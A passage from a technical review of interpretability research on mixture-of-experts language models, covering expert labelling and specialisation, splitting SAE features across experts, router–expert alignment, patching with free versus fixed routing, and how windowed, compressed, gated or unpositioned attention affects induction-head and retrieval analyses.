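The last control would be the most informative. If OLMo-7B matched OLMoE there, OLMoE's advantage would come from filtering the tokens, not from cleaner neurons. Until someone runs these controls, it is plausible that MoE models have cleaner neurons, but nobody knows how much cleaner.

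A better-matched experiment suggests the opposite for a different part of the layer. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained small dense and MoE models on the same 10 billion tokens, with nearly the same computation per token. A language model described each number in the layer's output $y$ from the passages where that number was largest. The researchers then measured how much better this description fitted new passages than one written for another number. The dense model scored 0.375 and the standard MoE model 0.268, with one trained copy of each.

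This doesn't contradict Herbst and colleagues. All the active experts add their outputs into the same vector, so the neurons inside each expert could be clean while the sum of the outputs is harder to read. Cleaner neurons therefore wouldn't necessarily make the residual stream easier to interpret.

### Labels for whole experts

If each neuron in an expert represented a single concept and the router sent the expert related tokens, one sentence might describe what the whole expert does. Herbst and colleagues tested this on hundreds of experts in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. They ranked text snippets by the size of the expert's largest contribution, $g_i\lVert E_i(x)\rVert$, and had a language model write a label from 20 of the top 40. A language model then used the label to identify which of 20 new snippets came from the same top 40, as half of them did. Most labels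 had an F1 score above 0.8.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) applied the same labelling method under harder conditions. Positive snippets could contain any token the router sent to the expert, not only the tokens where the expert's contribution was largest. Only 15% of the snippets were positive, and the judge was stricter. The labels scored an average of 0.383 on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 0.305 on OLMoE, where answering "yes" every time would score 0.26. On OLMoE, looking up which tokens most often go to each expert scored higher than the labels, at 0.342.

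Lasy and colleagues say the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, partly because always answering "yes" scores 0.67 on the original test. But the drop suggests that the labels describe an expert's strongest contributions much better than its typical ones.

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether experts affect the output as their labels predict. For 30 OLMoE experts, a language model used the labels to write prompts, each with a word that the expert should promote. The expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to that word. This shows that the labels predict routing, because OLMoE runs only 8 of its 64 experts on each token, so a random expert would run 12.5% of the time. It is weaker evidence about the expert's effect, because any expert that runs is among those eight. On prompts written for other experts, the expert didn't run in 80% of cases. This is weak evidence,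 since a random expert wouldn't run in 87.5% of cases. The researchers didn't remove any experts to see whether the prediction changed.

### What experts specialise in

The oldest proposal is that experts divide text by subject. The OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 technical reports both found that text from different domains activates markedly different sets of experts. Lasy and colleagues also cite some causal evidence, from work that removed half of a model's experts and kept most of its ability to write code.

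Other early reports suggested that experts specialise by token type. Mistral AI found no obvious link between topic and expert in Mixtral, and the developers of OpenMoE, an open research model, found that routing depended mostly on the token itself, regardless of context. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, suspect that both models were unusual. They think Mixtral's experts probably began as copies of one dense network and OpenMoE had too little training. They found that the first layer of gpt-oss-20b sends the word "apple" to many of the same experts in everyday text and in code, but that the overlap is smaller in later layers. Token identity may therefore explain routing in early layers better than in later ones.

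Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, tested word meaning more carefully. They took about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "carry" in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water", and counted how many experts each pair had in common. A second test kept the sentence fixed and replaced a word with one that did or didn't preserve its meaning. If two inputs share $o$ of their $N_A$ active experts, the overlap corrected for chance is

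$$\frac{o/N_A-N_A/N}{1-N_A/N}$$

In all six models, expert overlap was higher when the word's meaning stayed the same, and the difference was largest in the middle layers. Even Mixtral showed the effect, so its routing can't depend on tokens alone. But the effect was small, with average differences below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means identical experts. The prompts also asked the model to define the word, which may have made its meaning more prominent than it is in ordinary text.

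Herbst and colleagues propose that experts perform narrow tasks. One expert in OLMoE's last layer closes LaTeX brackets, and another completes the rules of role-playing games. To test this without human labels, they grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far each expert's promoted tokens differed from the layer's average. The differences were much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. But merging clusters can never increase this measure, so any expert that differs from the average at all tends to score higher with finer clusters. The individual examples are better evidence. With 5,000 clusters, the tokens the bracket expert receives differ little from the layer's average (0.065), while the tokens it promotes differ much more (0.349).

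SAE-based studies also find experts that specialize more narrowly than by subject, such as those for front-end web code in *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), but Lasy and colleagues argue that each expert combines many unrelated features. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) disputes division by subject more strongly, arguing that a "standing committee" of experts serves every domain.

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Counting how often each expert is used across whole collections of text will show experts specializing in subjects, while ranking snippets by an expert's largest contributions will show them specializing in narrow tasks. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer the most convincing reconciliation in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. In six models, they ranked neurons by the size of their contribution to the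 layer's output, including the router's weight, and took the top 6.25% in each layer. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%.

Neurons that ranked among the top for only one domain were concentrated in a minority of experts, and the router sent those experts more text from that domain. But the same experts also held important neurons for other domains, so an expert that receives more medical text does not necessarily specialise in medicine. The top neurons also depended on format. When the content was similar, multiple-choice questions and text for generation still shared only about 35% of their top neurons. Someone who compares mathematics questions with free-form medical text may therefore mistake a difference in format for one in subject.

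Wang and colleagues explain why experts' specialisms don't fit neatly into human categories. The router multiplies $x$ by a matrix, so similar vectors must receive similar scores, though different vectors can also be sent to the same experts. What an expert specialises in therefore depends on what the residual stream represents at that layer. In one test, they compared the experts used for different solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems. Solutions to the same problem by two different models shared about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly the same as solutions to different problems by one model, so which model wrote a solution mattered about as much as which problem it solved.

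They also found that the experts a model uses while reading a prompt can be a poor guide to the ones it uses while generating a response. In the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, a hard exam question and a passage about Wimbledon used almost the same experts while the model read them, but the routing diverged once the model began to answer the question. An expert label based only on prompts may therefore miss what the expert does during generation.

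### Models with hundreds of experts per layer

The evidence on word meaning covers the largest models. Olson and colleagues tested six models, including DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and runs 8 of 256 routed experts in each MoE layer. Of the six, DeepSeek-R1 showed the clearest pattern across layers. They also tested Llama 4 Maverick, which has 128 experts and runs one of them alongside a shared expert. Zhou and colleagues' work on domains includes two Qwen models with 256 experts per layer, but only 35 billion parameters each. Mankash and colleagues trained an MoE model with 768 experts per layer, but each expert has just eight neurons and the whole model has 364 million parameters.

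No one has tested the claim about cleaner neurons at that scale. Herbst and colleagues studied models with at most 128 experts per layer. They expect their results to hold in DeepSeek-V3 because its routing is similarly sparse, but its ratio of active to total experts is 0.03, half that of their sparsest model, and Kimi K3's is lower still at 0.018.

Their test would also need the missing controls before anyone could use it on Kimi K3. K3 has 93 layers with 896 experts in each, which makes roughly 80,000 candidates, and a sample of 5,000 tokens would give each candidate about 22 test tokens. If every candidate had a true accuracy of 0.8, about 600 of them would get a perfect score by chance.

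## Mixture-of-experts models: reading features and circuits through the router

A dense layer applies the same weights to every token, so explaining those weights explains the layer. In an MoE layer, the router selects which experts process each token, so an explanation has to cover both what the selected experts output and why the router selected them. Tools built for dense models usually still run, because an SAE only needs vectors to train on, but on their own they don't account for the router.

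### Splitting a feature over experts

An SAE trained on the output $y$ of an MoE layer sees only the sum of what the experts wrote. A researcher can still recover each expert's share exactly. Take one SAE feature, with encoder weights $w$ (one row of $W_e$) and bias $b$. Its value before the ReLU is $a=w\cdot y+b$. Since $y=\sum_i g_iE_i(x)$,

$$a=b+\sum_{i} g_i\,w\cdot E_i(x)$$

and each term in the sum is one expert's contribution. This works because the encoder is affine (a linear map plus a constant) up to the ReLU, and the ReLU leaves an active feature's value unchanged. A shared expert adds one more term. An SAE on the residual stream also needs a term for everything that was in the stream before the layer. If the model normalises the sum, as Gemma 4 does, every term gets a scale factor that depends on all the active experts together.

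Here is an invented example with two active experts, a two-dimensional output and two features:

| | Expert A | Expert B | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router weight | 0.7 | 0.3 | | |
| Expert output | (1, −1) | (4, 2) | | |
| Feature 1, $w=(1,\,0.5)$ | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | −0.2 | 1.65 |
| Feature 2, $w=(0,\,1)$ | 0.7 × (−1) = −0.7 | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 0 | −0.1 |

The layer's output is (1.9, −0.1), and applying the encoder to it directly gives the same totals. Expert B has 30% of the router's weight but supplies 81% of what the experts add to feature 1. Feature 2 is inactive because expert A's contribution cancels expert B's, so anyone who examines only active features will miss the cancellation.

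The split describes one run exactly but doesn't predict what would happen if an expert were removed. Subtracting B's term leaves feature 1 at 0.15. But if the model rescales its router weights to sum to one, A's weight would become 1 and the feature would be 0.3. A real router would also replace B with another expert.

### What counting selections misses

*SAE Interprets MoE* applies this split to layers 4, 30 and 46 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, using 1.5 billion tokens of text and one SAE per layer, each with about a million features. For each active feature on each token, the researchers kept only the positive contributions and converted them to shares of their total. They then averaged each expert's share over the text and rescaled the averages to sum to one across the layer's 128 experts. An expert "dominates" a feature if its final share is at least 0.2, compared with about 0.008 if all experts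 contributed equally.

In each layer, 57% to 62% of the features had exactly one dominant expert, and 85% to 93% had one or two. So although eight experts run on each token, a typical feature depends mainly on one or two of them.

The router's weights are much more even than the contributions. In layer 30, the largest of the eight weights averaged 0.23 and the smallest 0.07, while the largest contribution averaged 0.51 and the smallest 0.005. Sorting exaggerates this contrast, since even random shares look uneven once sorted. If we break a stick at random into eight pieces, the longest averages 0.34 of its length and the shortest 0.016. The measured contributions are more concentrated than that, but the count of dominant experts is better evidence because it follows the same expert across tokens. Repeating the count on an SAE with frozen random directions would show how much of the concentration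 comes from the features the SAE learned.

A selection count counts a token the same whether the expert supplied half of a feature or almost none of it. It also doesn't show why the expert mattered for that token. In layer 30, the router sends expert 72 mostly common words such as "the", "and" and "of", but the features this expert dominates concern exercise and health, and algorithms and data structures. One of these features is active only at the "<=" sign in a binary search, which a token count would not distinguish from any other "<=".

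Some experts have a clearer subject. GPT-5.5 judged that 87% of the features sampled from expert 50 concerned Java development, compared with 2% of features sampled from other experts. For a geometry expert, the figures were 78% and 2%. These are selected examples and may not be typical. Expert 72 has two unrelated subjects, so a single label would not describe every expert.

### Which features bring a token to an expert

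Lasy and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from features to routing. Their RouterInterp method uses an SAE on the residual stream just before the layer's attention. For each expert, they defined a margin as the expert's router score minus the score it must beat to be selected. They then used gradients to estimate how much each feature raised this margin, and kept the 45 features that raised it most specifically on tokens the expert received.

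For each feature, a language model received two sets of passages in which the feature was active. The token went to the expert only in the first set. The language model used these contrasts to write one description of the expert.

On the researchers' strict labelling test, these descriptions scored 0.492 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.602 for OLMoE, well above the scores for labels based on an expert's strongest contributions. When the language model saw ordinary passages routed to the expert, without grouping by feature, its descriptions scored 0.417 on gpt-oss-20b. The SAE features therefore help, but the descriptions are still rough. Slightly more than half of the snippets that a description assigned to an expert in gpt-oss-20b had not been routed to that expert.

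At layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, a classifier that uses the features directly predicted each expert's selection with an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.30 for a lookup based on the current token. Routing depends on several features at once. At layer 20, keeping only one active feature per token reduced the classifier's score from 0.79 to 0.28.

The result also depends on the SAE's quality. At layer 16, where the SAE reconstructed activations worst, it scored only 0.44, while a probe on the 128 most active residual-stream dimensions scored 0.56. Someone who tested only that layer might conclude that routing has no readable features, when the low score was due to the SAE's poor reconstruction.

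Lasy and colleagues argue that each expert combines unrelated features. As evidence, they sorted feature descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning and counted how many groups each expert's 20 most predictive features fell into. The average was 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 expected from random assignment. They predict that the features of an expert with a single domain would all fall into one group, which is too strict because a subject as broad as programming could easily span several. Experts therefore seem partly coherent but far from having one subject each.

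This is compatible with a Java expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B. RouterInterp finds the features that route tokens to an expert, while the exact split finds the features the expert writes. An expert could receive tokens for many reasons and still write mostly Java-related features. Applying both methods to the same layer would test whether this happens.

### Why routers and experts match

If the router and its experts learned separately, the reasons for choosing an expert might reveal little about what it computes. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, explain why the two are related. The router scores expert $i$ as $z_i=r_i\cdot x$, where $r_i$ is its row of the router matrix. Let $u$ be a row of the expert's $W_{\text{gate}}$ or $W_{\text{up}}$, which also multiplies $x$. With $\mathcal{L}$ as the training loss, the chain rule gives

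$$\nabla_{r_i}\mathcal{L}=\gamma\,x,\qquad \nabla_{u}\mathcal{L}=\delta\,x$$

where $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are single numbers. For each token sent to the expert, both gradients therefore point along the same vector $x$, or directly away from it. An expert that isn't selected receives no gradient from the prediction loss, so each router row and its expert accumulate the same history of tokens. This makes alignment likely but doesn't guarantee it, since $\gamma$ and $\delta$ can have different signs and the usual optimiser, AdamW, rescales each coordinate separately.

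The researchers tested the prediction on 1,000 Wikipedia titles in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B. In all three models, selected experts with higher router scores tended to have larger values of $W_{\text{gate}}x$ and $W_{\text{up}}x$. Differences between selected and unselected experts were less consistent. In OLMoE, selected experts had larger values for both matrices in every layer. In Qwen3, this was true only of the gate matrix, and in DeepSeek-V4-Flash the average gate difference was close to zero. Using OLMoE as a proxy would therefore somewhat overstate how well the prediction holds in the larger models.

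A causal test in OLMoE removed the component along the router's direction $r_i$ from each selected expert's input, one layer at a time, with that layer's experts and weights held fixed. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the prediction loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median of 32 control directions taken from the expert's own weights. But in every layer except one, removing at least one control direction raised the loss more. The router's direction therefore matters to the expert's computation, but it is not the main part of the input that the expert uses.

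The training recipe may also affect the match. Many developers add a load-balancing loss that penalises uneven use of experts, and the gradient of this loss updates every router row along $x$, including the rows of experts that weren't selected. Ahrac and colleagues trained two one-billion-parameter MoE models from the same initialisation, one with this loss and one that balanced expert use by adjusting a bias. The average cosine between router rows was 0.57 to 0.63 with the loss and 0.13 to 0.32 without it.

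They conclude that the loss breaks the match between routers and experts, which seems too strong. A component shared by every router row adds the same amount to every expert's score, so it changes neither the ranking nor the softmax weights. OLMoE, which they list as trained with such a loss, also has the clearest match of the three models. Still, two MoE models with the same number of experts can have rather different router geometry, so a direction found by comparing router rows in one may not have a counterpart in the other.

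### One dictionary for each expert

An SAE could use the router's choice if that choice reveals something about the computation. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) gave each of the 128 experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own dictionary of 512 features. When the router selects eight experts, only their dictionaries are used, and each contributes up to four features. Every feature belongs to a known expert, so it doesn't need to be split afterwards.

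The dictionaries were trained in two versions, an SAE and a transcoder. The SAE reconstructs an expert's output from itself. The transcoder predicts that output from the layer's input, so its features describe the expert's computation as well as the result. In the controls, dictionaries were either chosen by an expert's rank in the router's scores or reshuffled among the experts for each sequence. Dictionaries were evaluated by the share of variance they explained, averaged over three seeds.

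| How the dictionary is chosen | Features stored | Features considered per token | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's identity | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| Rank, wide dictionaries | 65,536 | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| Rank, narrow dictionaries | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| Identity, reshuffled | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

The rank controls are the fairest comparison. In the reshuffled transcoder, a dictionary has no information about which of the eight experts it should predict, so its low score is expected. Part of the advantage of using expert identity also comes from the experts' size. Each expert has 704 neurons and can write into at most 704 of the 2,816 dimensions, so identifying the expert narrows the possible outputs before any training. Bistras and Johnson acknowledge this effect but haven't measured how large it is.

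The experiment used only ten million training tokens and did not include an ordinary SAE on the layer's summed output. It also did not test whether people can interpret the features or how replacing the layer would affect the model's predictions. The results therefore support using expert identity when training a dictionary, but don't show that the resulting features are better explanations.

The transcoder result matters for circuits because researchers use transcoders to trace how features in one layer affect features in the next. In a dense model, an active feature writes along a fixed direction with a strength set by its own activation, but in an MoE model its output is also multiplied by $g_i$, which is zero when the router doesn't select its expert. A circuit diagram therefore needs to include the router, or to state that it holds only for one fixed set of experts and values of $g_i$.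 The transcoder also explains only 0.432 of the variance, so a circuit traced through this layer could miss much of what the layer computes.

### Interventions with free and fixed routing

A patch or steering vector changes the inputs to later routers as well as to later experts. Suppose the eighth-ranked expert leads the ninth by 0.02 in router score. A patch that shifts the gap by 0.03 swaps them, and a different set of weights processes the token from that point. In a dense model nothing comparable happens, so the researcher needs to measure the effect $F$ on the output twice:

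$$\Delta_{\text{free}}=F(\text{patch, free routing})-F(\text{clean})$$
$$\Delta_{\text{fixed}}=F(\text{patch, clean routing})-F(\text{clean})$$

The difference between them is the effect of letting the experts change in response to the patch.

In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced two or three experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B with ones the router hadn't selected. On 24 multiple-choice questions, they measured how much this changed the score gap between the reference answer and its strongest rival, both with later routing left free and with later experts held fixed. With later experts fixed, the average size of the effect was 91% of its free-routing value in Qwen and 93% in Gemma.

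The 7% to 9% figure for routing is an average, so it could hide larger changes that strengthen an effect on some questions and weaken it on others. Xu and colleagues' second result suggests that individual effects do change. Researchers often use gradients to predict which patches will matter instead of running them all. When routing was free to change, such a predictor had an average error of 0.055 in Qwen and 0.12 in Gemma. Holding the later expert choices fixed cut these errors to 0.0002 and 0.001. Gradients describe smooth changes and miss the jump when one expert replaces another, and quadrupling the number of gradient samples barely helped. Xu and colleagues built a better predictor that estimates these switches, but it currently takes more computation than running the patches.

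Fixing the routing can make the effect of steering larger. *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) found that steering methods designed for dense models worked poorly on Mixtral when routing was free to change, and much better when it was kept the same as in the unsteered run. Changing the routing alone can also change behaviour. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) left the hidden state unedited and forced a colon in code through the experts that normally process colons in clock times. The share of digits in the output rose to 44 times its level with a random path.

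A full test needs the following runs:

1. Run the clean prompt and record the selected experts and their weights at every layer and token.
2. Patch the run with its own activations. The output and routing should stay the same; if they don't, the code has a fault.
3. Apply the real patch with free routing and log which experts change.
4. Apply it again, forcing the clean experts from the patched layer onwards. Let their weights adjust at first, then fix the weights too if the result is unclear.
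5. Run the clean prompt without the patch, but force the experts selected in step 3. This measures the effect of routing alone.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with random vectors of the same length.

A researcher can force the router to select an expert by raising that expert's score to the token's highest score before the softmax, as in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025). This keeps the weights normalised but also raises that expert's weight, so for step 4 it is cleaner to specify the set of experts and compute their weights from the original scores. The log matters because an edit to the router may not change which experts are selected. *RouteVerify* (2026) replaced one example's router scores with another's, which changed the selected experts in 63 of 64 cases in a Gemma model but only 49 of 64 in a gpt-oss model.

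| Free routing | Fixed routing | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Large effect | Similar effect | The patch works mainly through the original experts and the attention layers, much as in a dense model |
| Large effect | Small effect | The patch works mainly by changing which experts run |
| Small effect | Large effect | The model can use the direction, but changes in routing cancel or disrupt its effect |
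| Small effect | Small effect | The direction has little influence here, or the patch is too weak or in the wrong place |

The free run, in which the router chooses experts for itself, is the better test of whether a steering vector works in practice, because fixed routing can give experts inputs that the router would never have sent them. Fixed routing is also harder to apply to generated text. Once the steered model writes a different word from the clean model, the clean run has no matching routing to copy. Researchers can avoid this by scoring a fixed continuation, or by running the unsteered model at each step on the text the steered model has written so far and copying its choice of experts.

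## Softmax attention that is windowed, compressed or positioned differently

A router changes which feed-forward weights process a token but leaves the attention heads unchanged. Most frontier-class models change attention too. In the designs covered here, each head still computes softmax weights, so a researcher can plot its attention map. But the head may be unable to attend to every earlier token, may read only compressed versions of those tokens, or may have no direct information about their positions.

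### Induction heads

Researchers carry over the induction head more often than any other finding about attention heads. An induction head continues repeated text. If B followed A earlier in the context, the head raises the score of B when A appears again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads play a major role in how large models learn from their context, beyond literal copying.

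In a two-layer model, the induction mechanism needs two heads. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it, so when B follows A, the vector at B contains information about A. When A appears again, the induction head in the second layer attends to the position preceded by A and copies the B there. The first step depends on position and the second on content. Larger models use more complex versions, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), but still match repeated sequences.

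To find induction heads, researchers give the model $N$ tokens followed by the same $N$ tokens again, and compute for each head

$$I=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}a_{N+j,\,j+1}$$

This is the average attention weight on the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) used $N=1{,}000$. In Gemma 2 2B, the best head scores 0.94, according to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026).

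### Sliding windows

A sliding-window layer sets $a_{ij}$ to zero when token $j$ is $w$ or more places before token $i$. In gpt-oss, such layers alternate with full-range ones, and $w$ is 128.

Previous-token heads work in any window because they reach back only one place. An induction head with a 128-token window can't copy from further back. On the repeated 1,000-token sequence, its target is 999 places away, so it scores exactly zero even if it copies perfectly at short range. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) similarly warns that in gpt-oss, once the first token leaves the window, zero attention to it results from the architecture and is not evidence about what the head has learned.

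Wide windows can cause the opposite mistake. Gemma 2 2B also has strong induction heads in layers 4, 17 and 22. Its even-numbered layers, counting from zero, have a 4,096-token window, so the heads in layers 4 and 22 look like full-range heads on a 2,000-token test but can't copy from 5,000 tokens back.

Information can travel further than one window by moving up to roughly $w$ tokens per layer. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek-AI's report on a 552-billion-parameter model, contains indirect evidence that this layer-by-layer route matters little in that model. Rebuilding the windowed keys and values exactly would require rerunning the last $L\times w$ tokens through the model's $L$ layers. DeepSeek reruns only the last $w$ and reports a negligible loss of performance. But 38 of the 40 layers also have long-range attention, so the route could matter more in a model with only a few full-range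 layers.

### Multi-head latent attention

Most current models encode position with rotary position embedding (RoPE). It rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position, so their dot product depends on the distance between the two tokens. Multi-head latent attention, the form of compression in Mistral Large 3 and GLM-5, keeps this positional part separate. The layer first compresses the residual stream $x$ into a short vector $c$, then builds each head's key and value:

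$$c=\mathrm{RMSNorm}(W_Dx),\qquad k_h=\bigl[\,U_hc\,;\ \mathrm{RoPE}(R_hx)\,\bigr],\qquad v_h=V_hc$$

The model stores $c$ and the small rotated part instead of full keys and values for every head. A search for induction heads works as before, because each head still has its own attention weights. But all heads in the layer read the same $c$, so patching it changes all of them. To test one head, a researcher has to patch that head's $k_h$ or $v_h$ after the expansion.

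S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained a 24-layer model of this kind with 114 million parameters and fine-tuned it on simple children's stories. They then compared probes on $c$, which has 128 numbers, with probes on the 512-number residual stream. At layer 12, the results were:

| Property | Accuracy from $c$ | Accuracy from residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the token is a character in the story | 0.955 | 0.955 |
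| Part of speech | 0.891 | 0.975 |
| Identity of the token | 0.734 | 0.965 |
| Position, in 16 bins | 0.217 | 0.372 |

They conclude that $c$ represents content and discards position. $c$ does lose position information, but "discards" is too strong. After subtracting chance (0.0625), $c$ keeps about half of the residual stream's accuracy on the position task. The perfect result for characters is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most words in a story don't name a character, so a probe that always answered "no" might do nearly as well.

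All five induction heads were in layer 12. S and colleagues suggest that the shared vector concentrates such heads in one layer, whereas ordinary models spread them across several. This is a hypothesis, because they trained only one model, with one seed, and had no matched model with ordinary attention. Trott's previous-token heads moved between layers when only the seed changed, so the induction heads' position in layer 12 may also depend on the seed.

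None of the study's results about $c$ is causal. The probes and head scores are correlational by design. In another experiment, the researchers added noise to the input and measured how much $c$ changed at each layer, weighted by how much the correct word's probability fell. Layer 15 scored highest, but they never restored its clean $c$ to see whether the prediction recovered. They acknowledge this and call the measure "disruption attribution" to distinguish it from patching.

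### Learned selection and merged tokens

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a layer in which a small extra network, the indexer, decides which earlier tokens the heads may use. For the current token $t$ and each earlier token $s$, it computes

$$I_{t,s}=\sum_j w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(q_{t,j}\cdot k_s)$$

and the heads then apply softmax attention only to the tokens with the highest scores. The layer keeps 2,048 tokens, according to *IndexCache* (2026). DeepSeek first trained the indexer to imitate the layer's combined attention, then trained the whole model with selection switched on. A head that attends to something the other heads ignore contributes little to that combined pattern, so the indexer may leave out its target.

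A zero in the attention map can therefore mean that the head ignored a token or that the indexer didn't select it. The usual induction test can't distinguish these cases, because its 2,000 tokens all fit within the 2,048 that the layer keeps. On longer prompts, the indexer favours relevant text, but imperfectly. In one layer of the model in *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026), it selected 58% of the tokens in the line that contained the answer, compared with 22% in the average line. DeepSeek-V3.2 has the same architecture as V3.1-Terminus except for this selection, so running the same head search on both, with longer prompts, would be close to a matched comparison, complicated mainly by V3.2's extra training.

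DeepSeek-V4 also merges tokens. Some layers compress every few tokens into one entry and select among the entries, while others compress much more heavily and read every entry. In the smaller V4-Flash, 21 layers select 512 entries and 20 read one entry per 128 tokens, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). Outside the added sliding window, no head attends to a single token, so a researcher can't measure the induction formula's $a_{N+j,\,j+1}$. They can instead measure the weight on the entry that contains the target, but the chance score is much higher. On the 2,000-token test, a head that spread its weight evenly would score about 0.09 with 128 tokens per entry, compared with less than 0.001 with separate tokens.

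V4.1-Flash also restricts which circuits can form. Its last 20 layers compute their long-range keys and values from the output of layer 20, not from their own inputs. What those layers write at one position can reach other positions only through the sliding window. So if a long-range induction head sits in layer 30, the previous-token step that feeds it must finish by layer 20. Patching layer 30 at a position 50,000 tokens back would have no effect on the current prediction, however important that position was. Some layers also reuse keys, values and selected entries from an earlier layer, so one patch can change attention in several layers.

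### Layers without position encoding

Some models use RoPE only in certain layers, commonly the windowed ones, and give the full-range layers no position encoding. Gemma 4 instead keeps the fastest quarter of the rotary frequencies in its full-range layers, as *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) explains. Induction heads can still match content in a layer without position encoding, but heads that attend a fixed distance back are more likely to be in layers that have it. Findings about how a model looks up an item in a list may not carry over to these designs.

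Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, studied such lookups in 22 open models. In one of their tasks, the prompt places 20 objects in lettered boxes and asks which box holds a particular object. They ran two such prompts and copied activations at the end of the question from the second run into the first, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. They constructed the prompts so that the new answer would reveal what the copied activations contained:

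- the place of the answer in the list (positional);
- the object to look for (lexical);
- a pointer to the answer itself (reflexive).

Their measure is the number of positional answers divided by the number of lexical and reflexive ones,

$$r_{\text{pos}}=\frac{P}{L+R}$$

with 1,000 samples on each of 29 tasks. The 13 models with the same RoPE in every layer ranged from 0.59 (Llama 3.1 8B) to 1.85 (Qwen2.5-72B). The nine that vary it between layers ranged from 0.28 (Gemma 4 2B) to 0.53 (Command R7B). Positional answers were the most common of the three kinds in every model of the first type and in none of the second. Earlier studies of these lookups used only models of the first type, so what they found about the balance between the three may not carry over to the second.

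The groups don't overlap, but 0.53 and 0.59 are close, and seven of the nine models in the second group are Gemma models. To isolate the cause, Enouen and Galhotra used three 665-million-parameter models that another team had trained with the same settings. The table shows the versions trained on contexts of 16,000 tokens. The last three rows are for tasks in which the model has to find values hidden in a long text.

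| | RoPE everywhere, no windows | RoPE everywhere, half the layers windowed | RoPE in windowed layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r_{\text{pos}}$ on the boxes task | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Probe for place in the list | 94.8% | 91.6% | 82.7% |
| Probe for the object | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| Find one of four keys, no shared words | 97.0% | 92.6% | 88.2% |
| Find one of four keys, half their words shared | 84.6% | 75.4% | 57.4% |
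| Return all values for one key | 35.0% | 44.0% | 80.8% |

Windowed attention alone didn't reduce positional retrieval, but removing RoPE from the full-range layers halved it. The patching result is causal, but the explanation that these models form a weaker record of each item's place in the list rests on correlational evidence from probes. The model without long-range RoPE is also much better at collecting everything relevant and worse at choosing between similar keys, so a benchmark average would hide the trade-off.

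The controlled result doesn't explain all of the larger comparison. Gemma 3 uses RoPE in every layer and changes only its rotation speeds, yet it scores between 0.34 and 0.48. Command R7B and SmolLM3, the two models with layers that lack position encoding, are the closest in their group to the ordinary models. Something else about the Gemma models, perhaps their training data or their higher proportion of windowed layers, probably contributes.

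An appendix reports tests of three hybrids with linear attention. None showed the shift, with ratios of 0.72 for Qwen3.5 4B, 0.60 for Granite-4.0-H 1B and 0.59 for RecurrentGemma 2B. Granite's result is the surprising one because its softmax layers have no position encoding. Its other layers process the whole sequence in order and may supply the missing position information. In Granite and RecurrentGemma, nearly half the answers fitted none of the three mechanisms, so the ratio describes only part of what these two models do.

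### Gates and learned sinks

Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve still has to put its weight somewhere. In most models, much of it goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Surveys of heads often treat heavy attention to this token as a sign that a head is idle.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, a study by Alibaba's Qwen team, added a gate that can switch off a head's output $o_i$:

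$$o_i'=o_i\odot\sigma(W_gx_i)$$

In a 15-billion-parameter MoE model, the gate reduced the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. The share fell much less when all heads shared one set of gate values (to 30.1%) or when the gate was applied to the values before attention (to 29.7%). Alibaba has since used the gate in Qwen3-Next, as Kim, Shin and Park (2026) note in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*.

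In a gated model, the attention map no longer shows how much a head contributes. The gate values in Qiu and colleagues' model averaged 0.116. A head could have an induction score of 0.9 and still add almost nothing to the residual stream. Researchers should therefore record the head's output after the gate.

In gpt-oss, each head has a learned number $s$ that competes with the real tokens:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(z_{ij})}{\exp(s)+\sum_m\exp(z_{im})}$$

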